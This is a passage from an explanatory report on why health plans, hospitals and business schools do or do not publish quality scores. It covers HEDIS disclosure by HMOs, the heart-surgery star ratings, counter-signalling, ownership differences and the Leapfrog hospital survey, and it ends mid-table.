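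Being older or part of a chain could make a health plan more or less likely to publish. Such a plan may already have the data systems it needs, so disclosure costs less. But buyers may also already know more about it, so it gains less by publishing. The estimates combine the two effects. After adjustment for other factors, larger, older and chain-affiliated plans were still more likely to publish HEDIS scores, so lower costs probably outweighed the smaller benefit. Most cost and demand factors had no detectable effect on when plans first applied for accreditation.

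### Good scores that attract costly patients

Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, identified a different reason why plans may not publish their results. A good score may attract people who need expensive care. For example, if a plan receives $5,000 a year for each member, cannot charge sick members more, and spends $9,000 a year treating a member with diabetes, it loses $4,000 a year on that member. HEDIS includes the share of diabetic members who receive an eye examination, so an excellent result on this measure could attract more diabetic members and reduce the plan's profit.

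Jung found that plans in markets with high-risk consumers were less likely to disclose their scores. Unravelling, in which plans disclose because silence would be taken as a sign of a poor score, still encouraged disclosure, but some plans stayed silent. A plan may withhold even a good score to avoid attracting high-risk customers. Competition could strengthen this motive, because a plan can avoid costly patients more easily when they have other insurers to join.

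Jin had assumed the opposite, that people at greater risk of illness would pay more for quality and so encourage disclosure. In her data, plans that applied for accreditation did tend to serve areas with more diabetes, smoking and excess weight, but those that published HEDIS results differed little from other plans in this respect. One possible explanation is that accreditation mainly concerns how a plan is managed, while a diabetic patient can use HEDIS results to see which plan looks after diabetics well. The fear of attracting costly patients may therefore have influenced decisions about HEDIS more than decisions about accreditation.

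### Did competition improve the scores?

Fewer plans might publish in crowded markets because plans there have worse scores. Scanlon, Swaminathan and Lee (2008) examined HEDIS scores and patient-survey results from 1998 to 2002 for every plan that submitted data to NCQA, including those that refused to publish, which were often weaker.

Markets with more competition tended to have lower quality. After lasting differences between plans and markets were allowed for, quality did not improve as competition increased, whether competition was measured by the number of HMOs or by market concentration. Earlier studies had similar results. Quality Digest (2005) reported on a study of 341 HMOs, led by Scanlon, in which less competition went with better performance on several measures, though not all. In 2006 Scanlon and colleagues found no link between competition and either the level of HEDIS scores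 for chronic illness or their rate of improvement.

Lower quality could therefore explain part of the difference in disclosure between crowded markets and others. It less convincingly explains Jin's finding that the share of applicants within a county fell as HMOs were added, because Scanlon and colleagues found no clear decline in quality as competition increased after they made a similar adjustment. This comparison is only indirect, since the two studies cover mostly different years.

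Scanlon and colleagues suggest that employers and patients may have preferred lower premiums to better care. If so, plans had little reason to improve their scores or publish them. Competition may also have fragmented the market. If a doctor treats patients from ten plans, for example, a plan that pays to improve that doctor's work gives most of the benefit to its rivals.

The evidence on hospitals is more favourable to competition, although *Ways to Improve Hospital Quality* (2022) calls it mixed. One study in the review *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (2024) covered 947 German hospitals and found that competition improved quality, measured by deaths within 30 days of stroke treatment. German hospitals are paid under a uniform system, so they have less scope to compete on price. HMOs could compete on premiums, which may be why competition did less for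 their quality.

### An experiment with the opposite result

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, found that competition increased disclosure in a laboratory experiment. The experiment adapted Jin, Luca and Martin's game, in which senders reveal or withhold a number that receivers then guess. In one version, each receiver faced a single sender. In the other, each receiver saw two senders' decisions side by side, guessed both numbers and chose the sender she preferred. A computer then paid only one of the two senders for that round, picking the preferred one with 75 per cent probability. The 173 participants played 30 rounds without learning the results between rounds.

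| Sender's number | Revealed with one sender | Revealed with two competing senders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

Competition most affected senders whose number was 2 or 3. Senders with a 5 already revealed it nearly every time, and those with a 1 had little reason to reveal it in either version. Receivers earned more because senders left them with fewer numbers to guess, though they did not become more sceptical of senders who stayed silent.

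The experiment differs from a health insurance market in ways that favour disclosure. Senders could not set prices, so disclosure could not start a price war. A silent sender also had no separate group of bargain hunters to serve, unlike the silent plan in the two-plan example, which earned 4. Finally, Sheth paid receivers for accurate guesses rather than for finding a high number, so they had good reason to prefer a sender who revealed a 2 to one who stayed silent. A patient is unlikely to choose a mediocre health plan just because she knows its exact quality.

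The number of rivals may also help explain the disagreement. Sheth compared one sender with two, while most HMOs in Jin's study already had several competitors. A second organisation in a market may encourage publication because buyers can now turn away from one that doesn't publish. A tenth may discourage it if several others have already published and an organisation can gain more by selling cheaply to the buyers they neglect than by publishing too.

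## Do strong and large organisations publish while weak ones hold back?

In the late 1990s, health plans with poor scores were the most likely to stop publishing. In *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, McCormick and colleagues tracked the HMOs that published HEDIS results in 1997 or 1998 to see which had stopped a year later. In 1998, 161 of the 329 plans that had published in 1997 stopped, and 130 others began. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23 per cent) stopped in 1999.

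The researchers ranked the plans on nine measures, averaged the ranks and divided the plans into thirds. After they adjusted for plan type and data collection method, the odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high in the lowest third as in the highest for the 1997 group, and 5.7 times as high for the 1998 group. Odds compare the number of plans that withdrew with the number that stayed, so the ratio of odds exaggerates the difference in likelihood when many plans withdraw. For example, if 64 per cent of low scorers and 33 per cent of high scorers withdrew, the ratio would be 3.6, although low scorers withdrew only about twice as often. On individual measures, low scorers were 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to withdraw as high scorers in the 1997 group, and 2.2 to 7.0 times as likely in the 1998 group.

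Every plan in this comparison was publishing when it earned its score, so the low scores can't be a consequence of withholding results that year. The link between low scores and later withdrawal may be stronger than the figures suggest, because plans knew their new scores before deciding whether to publish them, and a low scorer that had improved would probably have kept publishing. But McCormick and colleagues had no direct evidence of what executives were thinking. Some executives may have distrusted the comparison because not every plan's data had been audited.

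The withdrawals may also not all be separate decisions. More than half of those the study lists for 1998 carry the name of Cigna or Prudential, two national insurers. So many branches are unlikely to have left in the same year by coincidence, and their head offices may have decided for them. If so, the study contains far fewer than 161 independent decisions, and part of the link between withdrawal and low scores could reflect the policy of one or two insurers. The 1999 withdrawals are better evidence, because the most common name that year, United HealthCare, accounts for less than a third of the entries and the link with low scores was stronger.

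### What withdrawal does to the published average

When low scorers leave, the published average can rise while care gets worse. Suppose four plans publish in the first year, each loses two points in the second, and the weakest then withholds its score:

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 80 | 78 |
| Plan B | 70 | 68 |
| Plan C | 60 | 58 |
| Plan D | 50 | 48 (withheld) |
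| True average | 65 | 63 |
| Published average | 65 | 68 |

Anyone reading the published figures would think care had improved by three points. Plan B also looks exactly average in the second year, when it is really five points above average.

The real figures were even harder to interpret, because new plans kept replacing those that left. McCormick and colleagues concluded that nobody could know the average quality of American HMOs. NCQA had published its own comparison of plans that disclosed and plans that did not, but its 1998 report covered only 88 of the 161 plans that withdrew, because the others had sent it nothing.

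### Did publishing raise the scores?

Plans that publish might score better because publishing pushes them to improve, not only because good plans choose to publish. Jung (2010), in *The impact of information disclosure on quality of care in HMO markets*, tried to separate these explanations using 1,062 yearly observations of commercial HMOs from 1997 to 2000. All the plans had collected HEDIS data, and those that had declined to publish them served as the comparison group.

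Jung modelled the decision to publish and the quality score together, to try to remove the influence of unmeasured traits, such as good management, that could affect both. Jung estimated that publishing raised quality scores by about 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over 13 clinical indicators, though not every type of care improved.

That estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions about unobserved traits. It also looks rather large. In the Commonwealth Fund's figures for 1997, plans that published everything led the others by only 5 points on mammography. If part of such a gap arises because better plans choose to publish, the effect of publication should be smaller than the gap. The two studies cover different measures and years, so this comparison is only a reason for caution about the estimate.

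Both explanations could be true. A plan with a good score might publish it, then work to protect it because customers and rivals can see it. Plans with poor scores would escape that pressure by withholding theirs, and the gap between the two groups would widen over time.

### Comparison without exposure

Almost every American heart-surgery programme lets its professional society compare its results with those of its peers, but many have declined to publish them. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS) has run a registry of operations since 1989. It covers more than 95 per cent of adult heart operations in the United States, according to the society's *What is the STS National Database?* (updated July 2026), or more than 97 per cent, from more than 1,000 institutions, according to *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Adult Cardiac Surgery Database* (2025). To publish, a hospital department or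 surgical group must submit a separate consent form, and it can leave the publication programme at any time.

In 2010, the society began publishing results for coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries. Each participant gets one to three stars, based on patients' survival, complications, use of recommended drugs and surgical technique. Some commentators expected unravelling. *NEJM*, a Cardiovascular Business news report on articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quotes Ferris and Torchiana's prediction that the move would "certainly trigger a cascade of responses" and that programmes that did not publish would face scrutiny.

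The cascade was slow at best. *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons voluntary public reporting initiative* covers about 1,000 centres over nine half-yearly periods from 2010 to 2014, and the share that published ranged from 22.2 to 46.3 per cent. Those that published had better ratings and lower death rates:

| Rating | Published | Did not publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High performing | 23.2% | 7.6% |
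| Average | 72.3% | 78.6% |
| Low performing | 4.5% | 13.8% |

These percentages, combined with the overall distribution of ratings, imply that roughly 65 per cent of high performers published their results, compared with 36 per cent of average performers and 17 per cent of low performers. Quality clearly matters, but about a third of high performers kept their results private, and about one in six low performers published theirs.

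Centres that did not publish may have faced little penalty because not publishing revealed little about their performance. The chance that a centre was a low performer was 10.3 per cent overall and 13.8 per cent if it did not publish. For some operations, even published ratings barely distinguish one centre from another. Baptist Health's *STS Criteria*, which summarises the ratings of 982 participants for the period to the end of 2022, shows that 96.6 per cent got two stars for aortic valve replacement and 0.6 per cent got one.

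A surgical team that learns privately of its high infection rate can look for the cause before patients see the figure and go elsewhere. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, trace the difference between private and public comparison through the history of the specialty. Surgeons originally kept records to learn from one another, and in their meetings they treated complications as lessons rather than grounds for blame. Once the results became public, they also affected reputations, regulation and sometimes lawsuits.

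Trust in the figures seems to have made publication easier to accept. David Shahian, who led the society's work on its databases, said in the National Quality Forum's *Improving Patient Choice* that participation was high because doctors trusted the registry's data. He also told American Medical News (2010) that surgeons were willing to publish because the measures were scientifically rigorous. The group of Frederick Grover, a former president of the society, had a public rating at the launch, although it was only an average two stars. The society had also given programmes confidential feedback for three years before it invited them to publish, according to *Hospital Characteristics and Early Enrollment Trends in the American College of Cardiology*.

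The society's rules reduce both the risk and the reward of publishing. The society compares each participant with a national benchmark. It forbids participants to advertise direct comparisons with other hospitals and can discipline those that do. This protects weak programmes from rivals' advertising, but it also means a three-star programme can't advertise to patients that it outperforms a nearby hospital.

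*Building a patient-centred nationwide integrated cardiac care registry* reports that 14 of the 15 Dutch heart surgery centres voluntarily published their outcomes in 2022. Only 12 of 28 centres did so for implanted defibrillators, a newer part of the programme, up from 5 in 2019. The surgical rate may be high partly because, with only 15 centres in the country, one that didn't publish would be easy to notice.

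### Separating size from quality

A large organisation may publish a score that a small one would withhold, because the fixed costs of publishing are spread over more customers. Suppose publishing costs any health plan $200,000, which is $20 per customer for a plan with 10,000 customers and $2 for one with 100,000. In the basic unravelling example, a plan gains by publishing if its score is more than twice the cost per customer. If buyers judge a silent plan against others of its size, small plans publish scores above 40 and large plans publish scores above 4. A large plan that scores 30 would therefore publish, while a small plan with the same score would not.

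Chance also makes publication riskier for small organisations. If each patient has a 2 per cent risk of dying, a centre that performs 150 operations a year should expect three deaths, but has about a one in 12 chance of at least twice as many. A centre that performs 450 should expect nine deaths, and has only about a one in 200 chance of 18 or more. A careful rating allows for this, but a newspaper reader who sees only the death rate may not.

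*Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes*, a study of the American Heart Association's stroke registry, comes closest to separating the influence of size from that of quality. It found that each was independently associated with publication. By 2021, 65.3 per cent of the 2,423 hospitals published. The study measured size by the number of stroke admissions and quality by the awards that hospitals had won in 2018, the year before the publication programme began. Among hospitals with similar awards, ownership, location and teaching status, the odds of publishing were 2.07 times as high in the busiest quarter as in the least busy. Among hospitals of similar size, the odds were 3.32 times as high for those with a gold or silver award as for those without one.

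The fixed cost of collecting data can't explain much of that size effect, because every hospital in the stroke registry had already paid it. It may explain more of why larger HMOs were more likely to publish in Jin's study, where many HMOs had no scores at all. The registry's larger hospitals may have had more staff to prepare for publication, or cared more about national rankings, which gave credit for publishing.

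The heart-surgery figures show that a centre's size is a poor guide to its quality. Centres that published their results performed an average of 169 bypass operations a year, against 145 for the rest. High performers did the most, at 241, but low performers did 153, slightly more than the 139 at centres with average performance.

Belonging to a large system is different from being a large hospital, and in the cardiology programme hospitals in medium-sized systems were the most likely to publish. *Hospital Characteristics and Early Enrollment Trends in the American College of Cardiology* found that about 46 per cent of hospitals in systems of 3 to 20 published, compared with 26 per cent of those in larger systems and 29 per cent of those on their own or in pairs. Perhaps a medium-sized system can share expertise without needing a national head office to agree.

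In this programme too, higher-rated hospitals were more likely to publish. Among hospitals in the registry for procedures to open blocked arteries, 77.0 per cent of publishers had the top rating, against 44.2 per cent of the others. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of publishing were about eight times as high for hospitals with the top rating as for those with one or two stars. Only 4 of 561 hospitals dropped out after their first year, far fewer than the HMOs that withdrew. The same study also cites an American College of Surgeons programme in which, by contrast, neither past nor current performance predicted publication.

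### When the best have least to gain

An organisation that everyone already believes to be excellent has little to prove by publishing. It may even do better by staying silent, according to the theory of counter-signalling, which Feltovich, Harbaugh and To proposed in 2002. Unlike the simple unravelling argument, this theory takes into account that buyers have other information about quality, such as an organisation's reputation.

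Suppose applicants value a top business school at 100, a middling one at 60 and a weak one at 20. Top schools always have a good reputation, weak schools never do, and a middling school has a 40 per cent chance of one. Only top and middling schools can get a certain accreditation. Now suppose that the middling schools advertise it and the top schools don't. Applicants take an accredited school to be middling and a silent school with a good reputation to be top. Each school is then making its best choice:

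- A top school gets 100 by staying silent. If it advertised the accreditation, applicants would take it for a middling school and value it at 60.
- A middling school gets 60 by advertising. If it stayed silent, applicants would value it at 100 with 40 per cent probability and at 20 otherwise, which averages 52.

Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, looked for this pattern on the websites of 240 American business schools in 2012. They recorded whether each school displayed any ranking on its main pages, and compared this with its position in the *U.S. News & World Report* list:

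| Position in *U.S. News* | Schools displaying a ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 9% |
| 11–25 | 40% |
| 26–50 | 88% |
| 51–75 | 76% |
| 76–116 | 67% |
| Unranked | 66% |

The top group is so small that 9 per cent probably means a single school, but the gap between it and the middle is too wide to dismiss. Cost can't explain the gap, since adding a line to a website costs almost nothing. Among schools with similar positions, those that appeared more often in the *New York Times* were also slightly less likely to display a ranking. Luca and Smith describe a fall of 4.1 percentage points for each 1 per cent more mentions, but their estimate uses the logarithm of mentions, so doubling the mentions would go with a fall of only about 3 points.

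Counter-signalling fits best where the information is coarse. The Princeton Review named about 300 top business schools without ranking them. None of the schools in the *U.S. News* top 50 mentioned being on the Princeton Review list, while about 30 per cent of unranked schools did. A famous school that advertised its place would be grouping itself with hundreds of lesser ones. This explanation is weaker for exact rankings, because a school that says it is third does not risk being mistaken for the fiftieth. Such a school may stay silent just because applicants already know its rank.

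Business schools also differ from health plans in that anyone could look up their *U.S. News* rankings, so a school that left its ranking off its website was only choosing not to advertise it. Of the schools that did mention rankings, 72 per cent left out something useful, for example by calling themselves "top 20" when they were exactly 20th or by quoting an old result.

Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026) describes research by Moos in which prospective students could take a school's absence from a ranking as neutral. A lower-status school might then prefer to stay out, since appearing invites closer scrutiny of its faults.

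There is little evidence that top hospitals hold back their results. Cleveland Clinic's *Public Reporting of Cardiovascular Outcomes* claims that the clinic was the only one of the ten leading American heart programmes in 2013–14 with public ratings in all three categories of surgery then available. That would fit counter-signalling by the other nine, but the clinic was advertising itself, and some of the others had done too few operations to be rated. All 48 hospitals in the stroke registry that ranked among the national top 50 for neurology in 2021 published their results. The ranking gave credit for publication, so these hospitals had a reason to publish that famous business schools did not have.

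Counter-signalling gives a reason for silence mainly to organisations with an established reputation, and most of the high performers in a registry of 1,000 centres probably don't have one. Patients may already know the Cleveland Clinic by name, but a three-star surgical group in a small city has few ways other than publishing its rating to show that it is good.

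## Does it matter who owns the organisation?

Owners differ in what they gain by withholding a bad result. Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) argues that when buyers cannot easily judge the quality of a service, a for-profit provider can skimp on it and pass the savings to its investors. A non-profit may earn a surplus but cannot distribute it to the people who control it, so they have less reason to skimp. Buyers who know this may trust a non-profit even when they can't check its work. Horwitz and Nichols's *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (2007) calls this kind of argument the most common explanation of why non-profit and for-profit hospitals survive in the same market.

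### What each owner might want

Trust could make a non-profit less likely to publish. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that publishing costs $10 per customer and buyers pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. They believe that for-profit scores run evenly from 0 to 100 and non-profit scores from 40 to 100. For-profits publish if they score above 20, as before. For non-profits, the threshold is:

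t − 10 = (40 + t)/2, so t = 60

A non-profit that scores 50 doesn't publish its result, because buyers pay it $50 on trust and it would keep only $40 if it published. A for-profit with the same score does publish. If buyers are right about the scores, 80 per cent of for-profits publish but only 67 per cent of non-profits do, even though the non-profits are better on average.

However, the managers of a non-profit may also want patients to be informed, whether or not it brings in money. If they value this at $6 per customer, publishing in effect costs them $4. Their threshold falls to 48, so 87 per cent of non-profits publish. Hansmann's argument is therefore compatible with either type publishing more.

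For-profit organisations have a simpler motive than public bodies. They publish results only when doing so helps sales. Public bodies depend more on governments than on customers. A public hospital may lose little if patients ignore its good scores, but a minister can order it to publish, or may prefer that it doesn't, to avoid bad headlines.

Some economists doubt that non-profit status reveals much about motives. Horwitz and Nichols describe a theory by Pauly and Redisch (1973) in which a non-profit hospital's doctors take its profits as pay and perks. In another, by Hirth, some non-profits are sincere and others are for-profits in disguise. If either theory is right, non-profits and for-profits could differ little in how often they publish their results.

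### Health plans, hospitals and hospices in the United States

There is little direct evidence, and much of it comes from studies that were mainly about something else. In Jin's data on HMOs, 67.7 per cent of those that published HEDIS results between 1996 and 1998 were for-profit, a significantly lower share than among those that didn't publish. Jin does not give the for-profit share among non-publishers, but with 533 yearly observations of publishers and about 1,400 of non-publishers, it would have to be about six percentage points higher for the difference to be as significant as she reports. That would mean roughly 32 per cent of non-profits published, against 26 per cent of for-profits. These figures are not adjusted for size, age or location, and Jin reports no estimate for tax status that is.

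The share of for-profits did not differ significantly between health plans that applied for accreditation and those that did not. Accreditation could help plans win contracts with large employers, while HEDIS scores probably had less effect on sales. This fits the idea that for-profits disclose when it is profitable, although the two kinds of disclosure differ in other ways.

McCormick and colleagues found that investor-owned HMOs were also much more likely than non-profits to stop publishing in 1998. That gap had nearly disappeared a year later.

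Hospitals show a difference even when patients cannot see the results. Since July 2024, Medicare has required hospitals to collect questionnaires from patients before and about a year after hip and knee replacements. In the first half of 2023, hospitals could submit these data voluntarily and get confidential feedback. Berlin, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Low participation in voluntary period for patient-reported outcome performance measures*, counted those that did:

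| Owner | Hospitals | Submitted data | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-profit | 1,944 | 86 | 4.4% |
| For-profit | 604 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Government | 372 | 5 | 1.3% |

If for-profits had joined at the same rate as non-profits, about 27 would have taken part instead of 10. Fear of exposure probably does not explain the difference, because the feedback was confidential. For-profits may have seen little point in paying early for data that would attract no patients. But participants were also more often large, urban teaching hospitals, and Berlin and colleagues could not adjust for such differences with only 101 participants. The low rate among government hospitals could also reflect their size or resources.

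The cardiology programme described earlier, in which hospitals chose whether to publish their results, uses different ownership categories. *Hospital Characteristics and Early Enrollment Trends in the American College of Cardiology* reports that 62 per cent of university-owned hospitals published, compared with 30 per cent of private hospitals and 4 of the 28 government hospitals. After adjustment for performance, system size and other characteristics, the odds of publishing were 2.2 times as high for university hospitals as for private ones and 3.9 times as high as for government ones, though the margin of error for the second figure runs from 1.03 to 14.3. The study cannot test Hansmann's argument because its "private" category includes both non-profit and for-profit hospitals. It does suggest that a non-profit's particular mission may matter, since university hospitals have academic reasons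 to care about data and national rankings.

Hospices, which care for dying people, provide some evidence that for-profit organisations withhold results even when it costs them money. *In Search of Hospice Information* found that for-profit hospices were less likely to show quality indicators on Medicare's comparison website. It also cites Hsu and colleagues, who found that hospices that chose not to submit data, despite a financial penalty, were more often for-profit, had fewer nurses for their patients and were less often accredited. Some of these hospices may well have been hiding poor care, but some gaps on the website could be innocent, because a hospice needed a minimum number of patient stays before it could show a score.

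### German hospitals

Germany is a useful comparison because no type of owner dominates. Of the 1,628 hospitals in *Evaluation of the federal hospital atlas*, 37 per cent were public, 35 per cent non-profit and 28 per cent private. But German hospitals have had to publish regular quality reports since 2005, so their only choice is what else to do with the reports.

Auras, de Cruppé and colleagues (2012), in *Mandatory quality reports in Germany from the hospitals' point of view*, surveyed hospital leaders about this in 2010. Of the 748 hospitals in the sample, 333 took part, and 137 gave a legible answer when asked about further uses of the report. Two researchers sorted the answers into internal purposes, such as quality management and comparison with competitors, and external ones, such as marketing and information for referring doctors:

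| Owner | Hospitals answering (approximate) | Internal only | External only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 63 | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Charitable | 51 | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| Private | 23 | 35% | 57% | 8% |

Private hospitals seem keener to use their reports to attract patients, as one would expect, but few of them responded. Auras and colleagues therefore counted each private hospital as 1.62 hospitals and each public one as 0.70, to match the national mix. As a result, their significance test treats about 23 private hospitals as 37, and gives a 2.4 per cent probability that differences this large would arise by chance. Removing the weights recovers the real numbers to within about one hospital, and with those numbers the probability is between 4 and 7 per cent. Auras and colleagues describe the result as only a basis for hypotheses.

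The same survey found no significant differences by ownership in what hospitals thought of the reports. More private hospitals (41 per cent) than public ones (24 per cent) considered them suitable for showing the quality of care, but the difference was not significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Few hospitals of any type thought the reports were worth the effort.

Publishing results may also affect how hospitals behave. *Can competition improve hospital quality of care?* examined the 2008 release of German hospitals' quality data on public websites. Quality improved where competition was stronger, mainly because of highly specialised non-profits and moderately specialised for-profits. The study suggests that a specialised hospital can profit from the extra patients that good results attract, while a general hospital may not be able to afford the improvements. If so, a hospital's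 range of services may matter at least as much as who owns it.

### Ownership or quality?

For-profits might publish less simply because they have worse results. *Assessing the quality of public services* (Kunz, Propper and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,197 American hospitals using fines that Medicare imposed between 2012 and 2016. Medicare fined hospitals when too many patients treated for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia had to return within 30 days.

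For-profit hospitals were fined in 54.5 per cent of cases and other hospitals in 47.4 per cent. When the researchers adjusted for local incomes, hospital size and other characteristics, and compared hospitals in the same region, the for-profits were still about 5 percentage points more likely to be fined. Their patients were not significantly more likely to die within 30 days.

The difference was concentrated in chains. Among chain hospitals, for-profits were 6.5 points more likely to be fined. Among independent hospitals, they were 3.4 points less likely. That estimate is too imprecise to show that independent for-profits were better, but it makes a gap as large as the one in chains improbable. Chain hospitals as a whole did no worse than independent ones, so chain membership was linked to lower quality only when the hospital was also for-profit.

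Market concentration mattered too, especially for chains of more than 20 hospitals. In a market of average concentration (about 1,400 on an index where a monopoly scores 10,000), for-profits in these large chains were 4.3 percentage points more likely to be fined. The estimated gap is about 1 point in a market with almost no concentration and about 8 points in one that scores 3,000. For-profits may have less reason to maintain quality when patients have few alternatives. But Kunz and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and they measured quality rather than disclosure.

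A difference of this size would probably explain only part of the gap in publication. Suppose for-profit heart-surgery centres had five percentage points more low performers than non-profits and five fewer high performers, and ownership had no other influence. Their publication rate would be only about 2.4 points lower, based on the rates given earlier for high performers (65 per cent) and low performers (17 per cent). This is less than half of the six-point gap implied by Jin's figures. The comparison is rough, because HMOs are not heart-surgery centres and their quality gap may have been larger, but it leaves open the possibility that ownership matters in other ways.

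### When non-profits have for-profit neighbours

The difference between owners may also depend on who else is in the market. Horwitz and Nichols found that non-profit hospitals were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones in markets where for-profits held a large share. Government hospitals followed a similar but weaker pattern, and for-profits showed no consistent pattern.

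The likely reason is that for-profit rivals take the profitable patients who fund a non-profit's unprofitable care. Suppose a non-profit makes a $5 million surplus on surgery and spends all of it on psychiatric emergency care. If a for-profit rival takes enough surgical patients to cut that surplus to $3 million, the non-profit has to find $2 million elsewhere or cut its psychiatric care. If it cuts the care, its services become more like its rival's, even though its aims haven't changed. Horwitz and Nichols found no significant effect of for-profit rivals on non-profits' margins, and concluded that at least some non-profits were probably trying to provide as much care as they could afford.

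Non-profits might have behaved differently because of where they were located, though the results were similar when the researchers classified hospitals by their initial market type. The study also covers medical services, so we can only infer how it applies to publication. A non-profit under financial pressure might cut the staff who prepare its quality data, or publish good scores to win patients back. In both cases its decision would depend more on money than it would in a market without for-profits. Studies that compare owners in mixed markets may therefore understate how differently they would behave if they did not share a market.

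### Who decides in a chain?

Hospital systems can make reporting cheaper, because one quality office can serve every hospital. In the cardiology programme, the adjusted odds of publishing were 2.3 times as high for hospitals in systems of 3 to 20 as for those on their own or in pairs. The largest systems published less often than the medium-sized ones, although their costs per hospital should have been the lowest. One possible reason is that a head office can also refuse publication for all its hospitals.

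Jin measured how closely the HEDIS choices of sister HMO plans, those with the same owner, matched. The correlation between sister plans was 0.53 in 1996 and 1997, and 0.39 in 1998, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical behaviour. The correlation between competing plans never exceeded 0.16. If each plan had responded only to local employers and rivals, its choices should have resembled those of its neighbours more than those of a sister plan in another state.

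Head offices may have made these choices even though NCQA dealt only with individual plans, since a plan can submit its own form on head office's instructions. Sister plans may also have made similar choices independently because they shared data systems and had similar scores, which is closer to Jin's interpretation.

Whatever the cause, the choices of branches in the same chain are not independent evidence. With correlations as high as those in 1996 and 1997, 20 branches of one chain provide roughly as much information about the effect of ownership as two or three unrelated plans. All 20 normally have the same owner, so one company's policy can look like a difference between for-profits and non-profits. This may be why the ownership gap in withdrawals was so large in 1998, when Cigna and Prudential plans dominated the list, and so small a year later.

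## How much do buyers, governments and peers change the decision?

An organisation that would rather keep its results private may publish them if withholding them costs it money. Large American employers, which pay hospital bills through their workers' health insurance, have tried to put this financial pressure on hospitals.

### Employers and the Leapfrog survey

In 1998 a group of business leaders unhappy with the cost and safety of hospital care began planning their own way to assess it, according to *Factors associated with participation in the Leapfrog Groups annual survey* (Zikos and Kato, 2025). Their organisation, the Leapfrog Group, launched a voluntary hospital survey in 2001. The survey asks mainly about procedures, such as whether doctors order drugs through a computer that flags a dangerous dose. Participation is free, and Leapfrog publishes how close each hospital comes to its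 standards. Hospitals therefore can't submit their answers and keep the results private, which many health plans did with HEDIS.

Participation grew slowly. In the early 2010s fewer than half of about 2,600 hospitals took part. The share was 64 per cent in 2023 and later reached 79 per cent, according to a court order filed with the *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026) of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 Leapfrog announced a record of more than 2,400 participating hospitals, which hold over 80 per cent of the country's inpatient beds. The total of more than 6,000 facilities in Medical Economics' *Record number of U.S. hospitals, surgery centers now publicly rated* (2026) overstates how many volunteered, because it includes over 3,900 outpatient surgery centres. Leapfrog can also rate these centres from Medicare data, and only hundreds of them submitted anything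 themselves.

Leapfrog credits much of the record to regional coalitions of employers, which press local hospitals to take part. That pressure does not always work. Oklahoma has such a coalition, but only 13 of its 90 hospitals took part, according to *Transparency in Hospital Safety* (Erdmann, Marshall and Lay). Employers have also been reluctant to pay for the information. *Leapfrog Group's legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality* (Bannow, 2026) reports that the founders expected large employers to fund Leapfrog, but the plan failed. Most of its revenue now comes from hospitals, which pay to advertise their results.

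### Who answers, and who stops short

Zikos and Kato studied 273 hospitals that answered the 2024 survey and 168 that did not, in five Midwestern states. Those that answered had 261 beds on average, compared with 168 for those that didn't. Hospitals in a Medicare programme that rewards them for saving money were also more likely to answer, perhaps because they already collected much of the data.

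The hospitals that answered the survey had higher death rates from heart attacks and strokes than those that did not, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for size, staffing and teaching status. The study therefore shows no sign that worse hospitals stayed silent, as they tended to do in the heart-surgery registry. This evidence is weak, however, because the data on deaths end in 2018, six years before the survey, and a hospital's care can change a lot in that time.

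Completing the survey takes work, but not a prohibitive amount. Erdmann and colleagues followed a 199-bed Oklahoma hospital through its first attempt in 2023. Twelve people, including the chief executive and five department directors, spent 117 hours on it according to the study's abstract, or 177 according to its main text. The researchers also funded a part-time project manager. The chief executive agreed to take part because he hoped to improve the hospital's C in Leapfrog's separate safety grades. His staff finished the survey before the deadline, but he decided not to submit it.

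Staff saw little point in reporting a poor result that they could improve before the next survey, though many departments used the exercise to set 90-day improvement goals. The chief executive estimated that meeting Leapfrog's standards all year would take at least four more staff, probably nurses, at a cost of $325,000 a year, which he could not justify. Even 177 hours of staff time would cost only a small fraction of that, so achieving a good result would have cost this hospital far more than reporting one. This is a single case, though, and one of the researchers was Leapfrog's unpaid regional representative.

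A good survey score may not mean that fewer patients die. Zikos and Kato cite a study by Kernisan and colleagues that found no significant difference in inpatient deaths between hospitals with higher and lower scores. They also cite a study by Smith and colleagues in which hospitals' self-assessments were more favourable than their publicly reported outcomes.

According to Leapfrog's website, as quoted by Healthcare Dive, patients at hospitals graded C, D or F are twice as likely to die a preventable death as patients at hospitals graded A. That claim is about the letter grade, so it can be true even if survey scores don't track deaths. Half of the grade comes from outcomes, such as infections and falls, while much of the survey covers whether a hospital has systems to prevent them.

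### Giving silent hospitals a score

The letter grades also gave Leapfrog a way to pressure hospitals that ignored the survey. Since 2012 it has graded hospitals from A to F, using 22 measures drawn from the survey and Medicare data. Until 2026 it graded hospitals even if they hadn't answered the survey, filling some of the gaps with imputed scores.

The imputed scores covered four measures: computerised drug orders, barcode checks on drugs, specialist staffing in intensive care, and hand hygiene. Leapfrog first looked for a recent score from the same hospital. If there was none, it used to assign the average for similar hospitals on three of the measures, and a low score for intensive-care staffing. From autumn 2024 it assigned the lowest score of any participating hospital on all four:

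| Measure | Imputed score from autumn 2024 (out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Computerised drug orders | 15 |
| Barcode checks on drugs | 25 |
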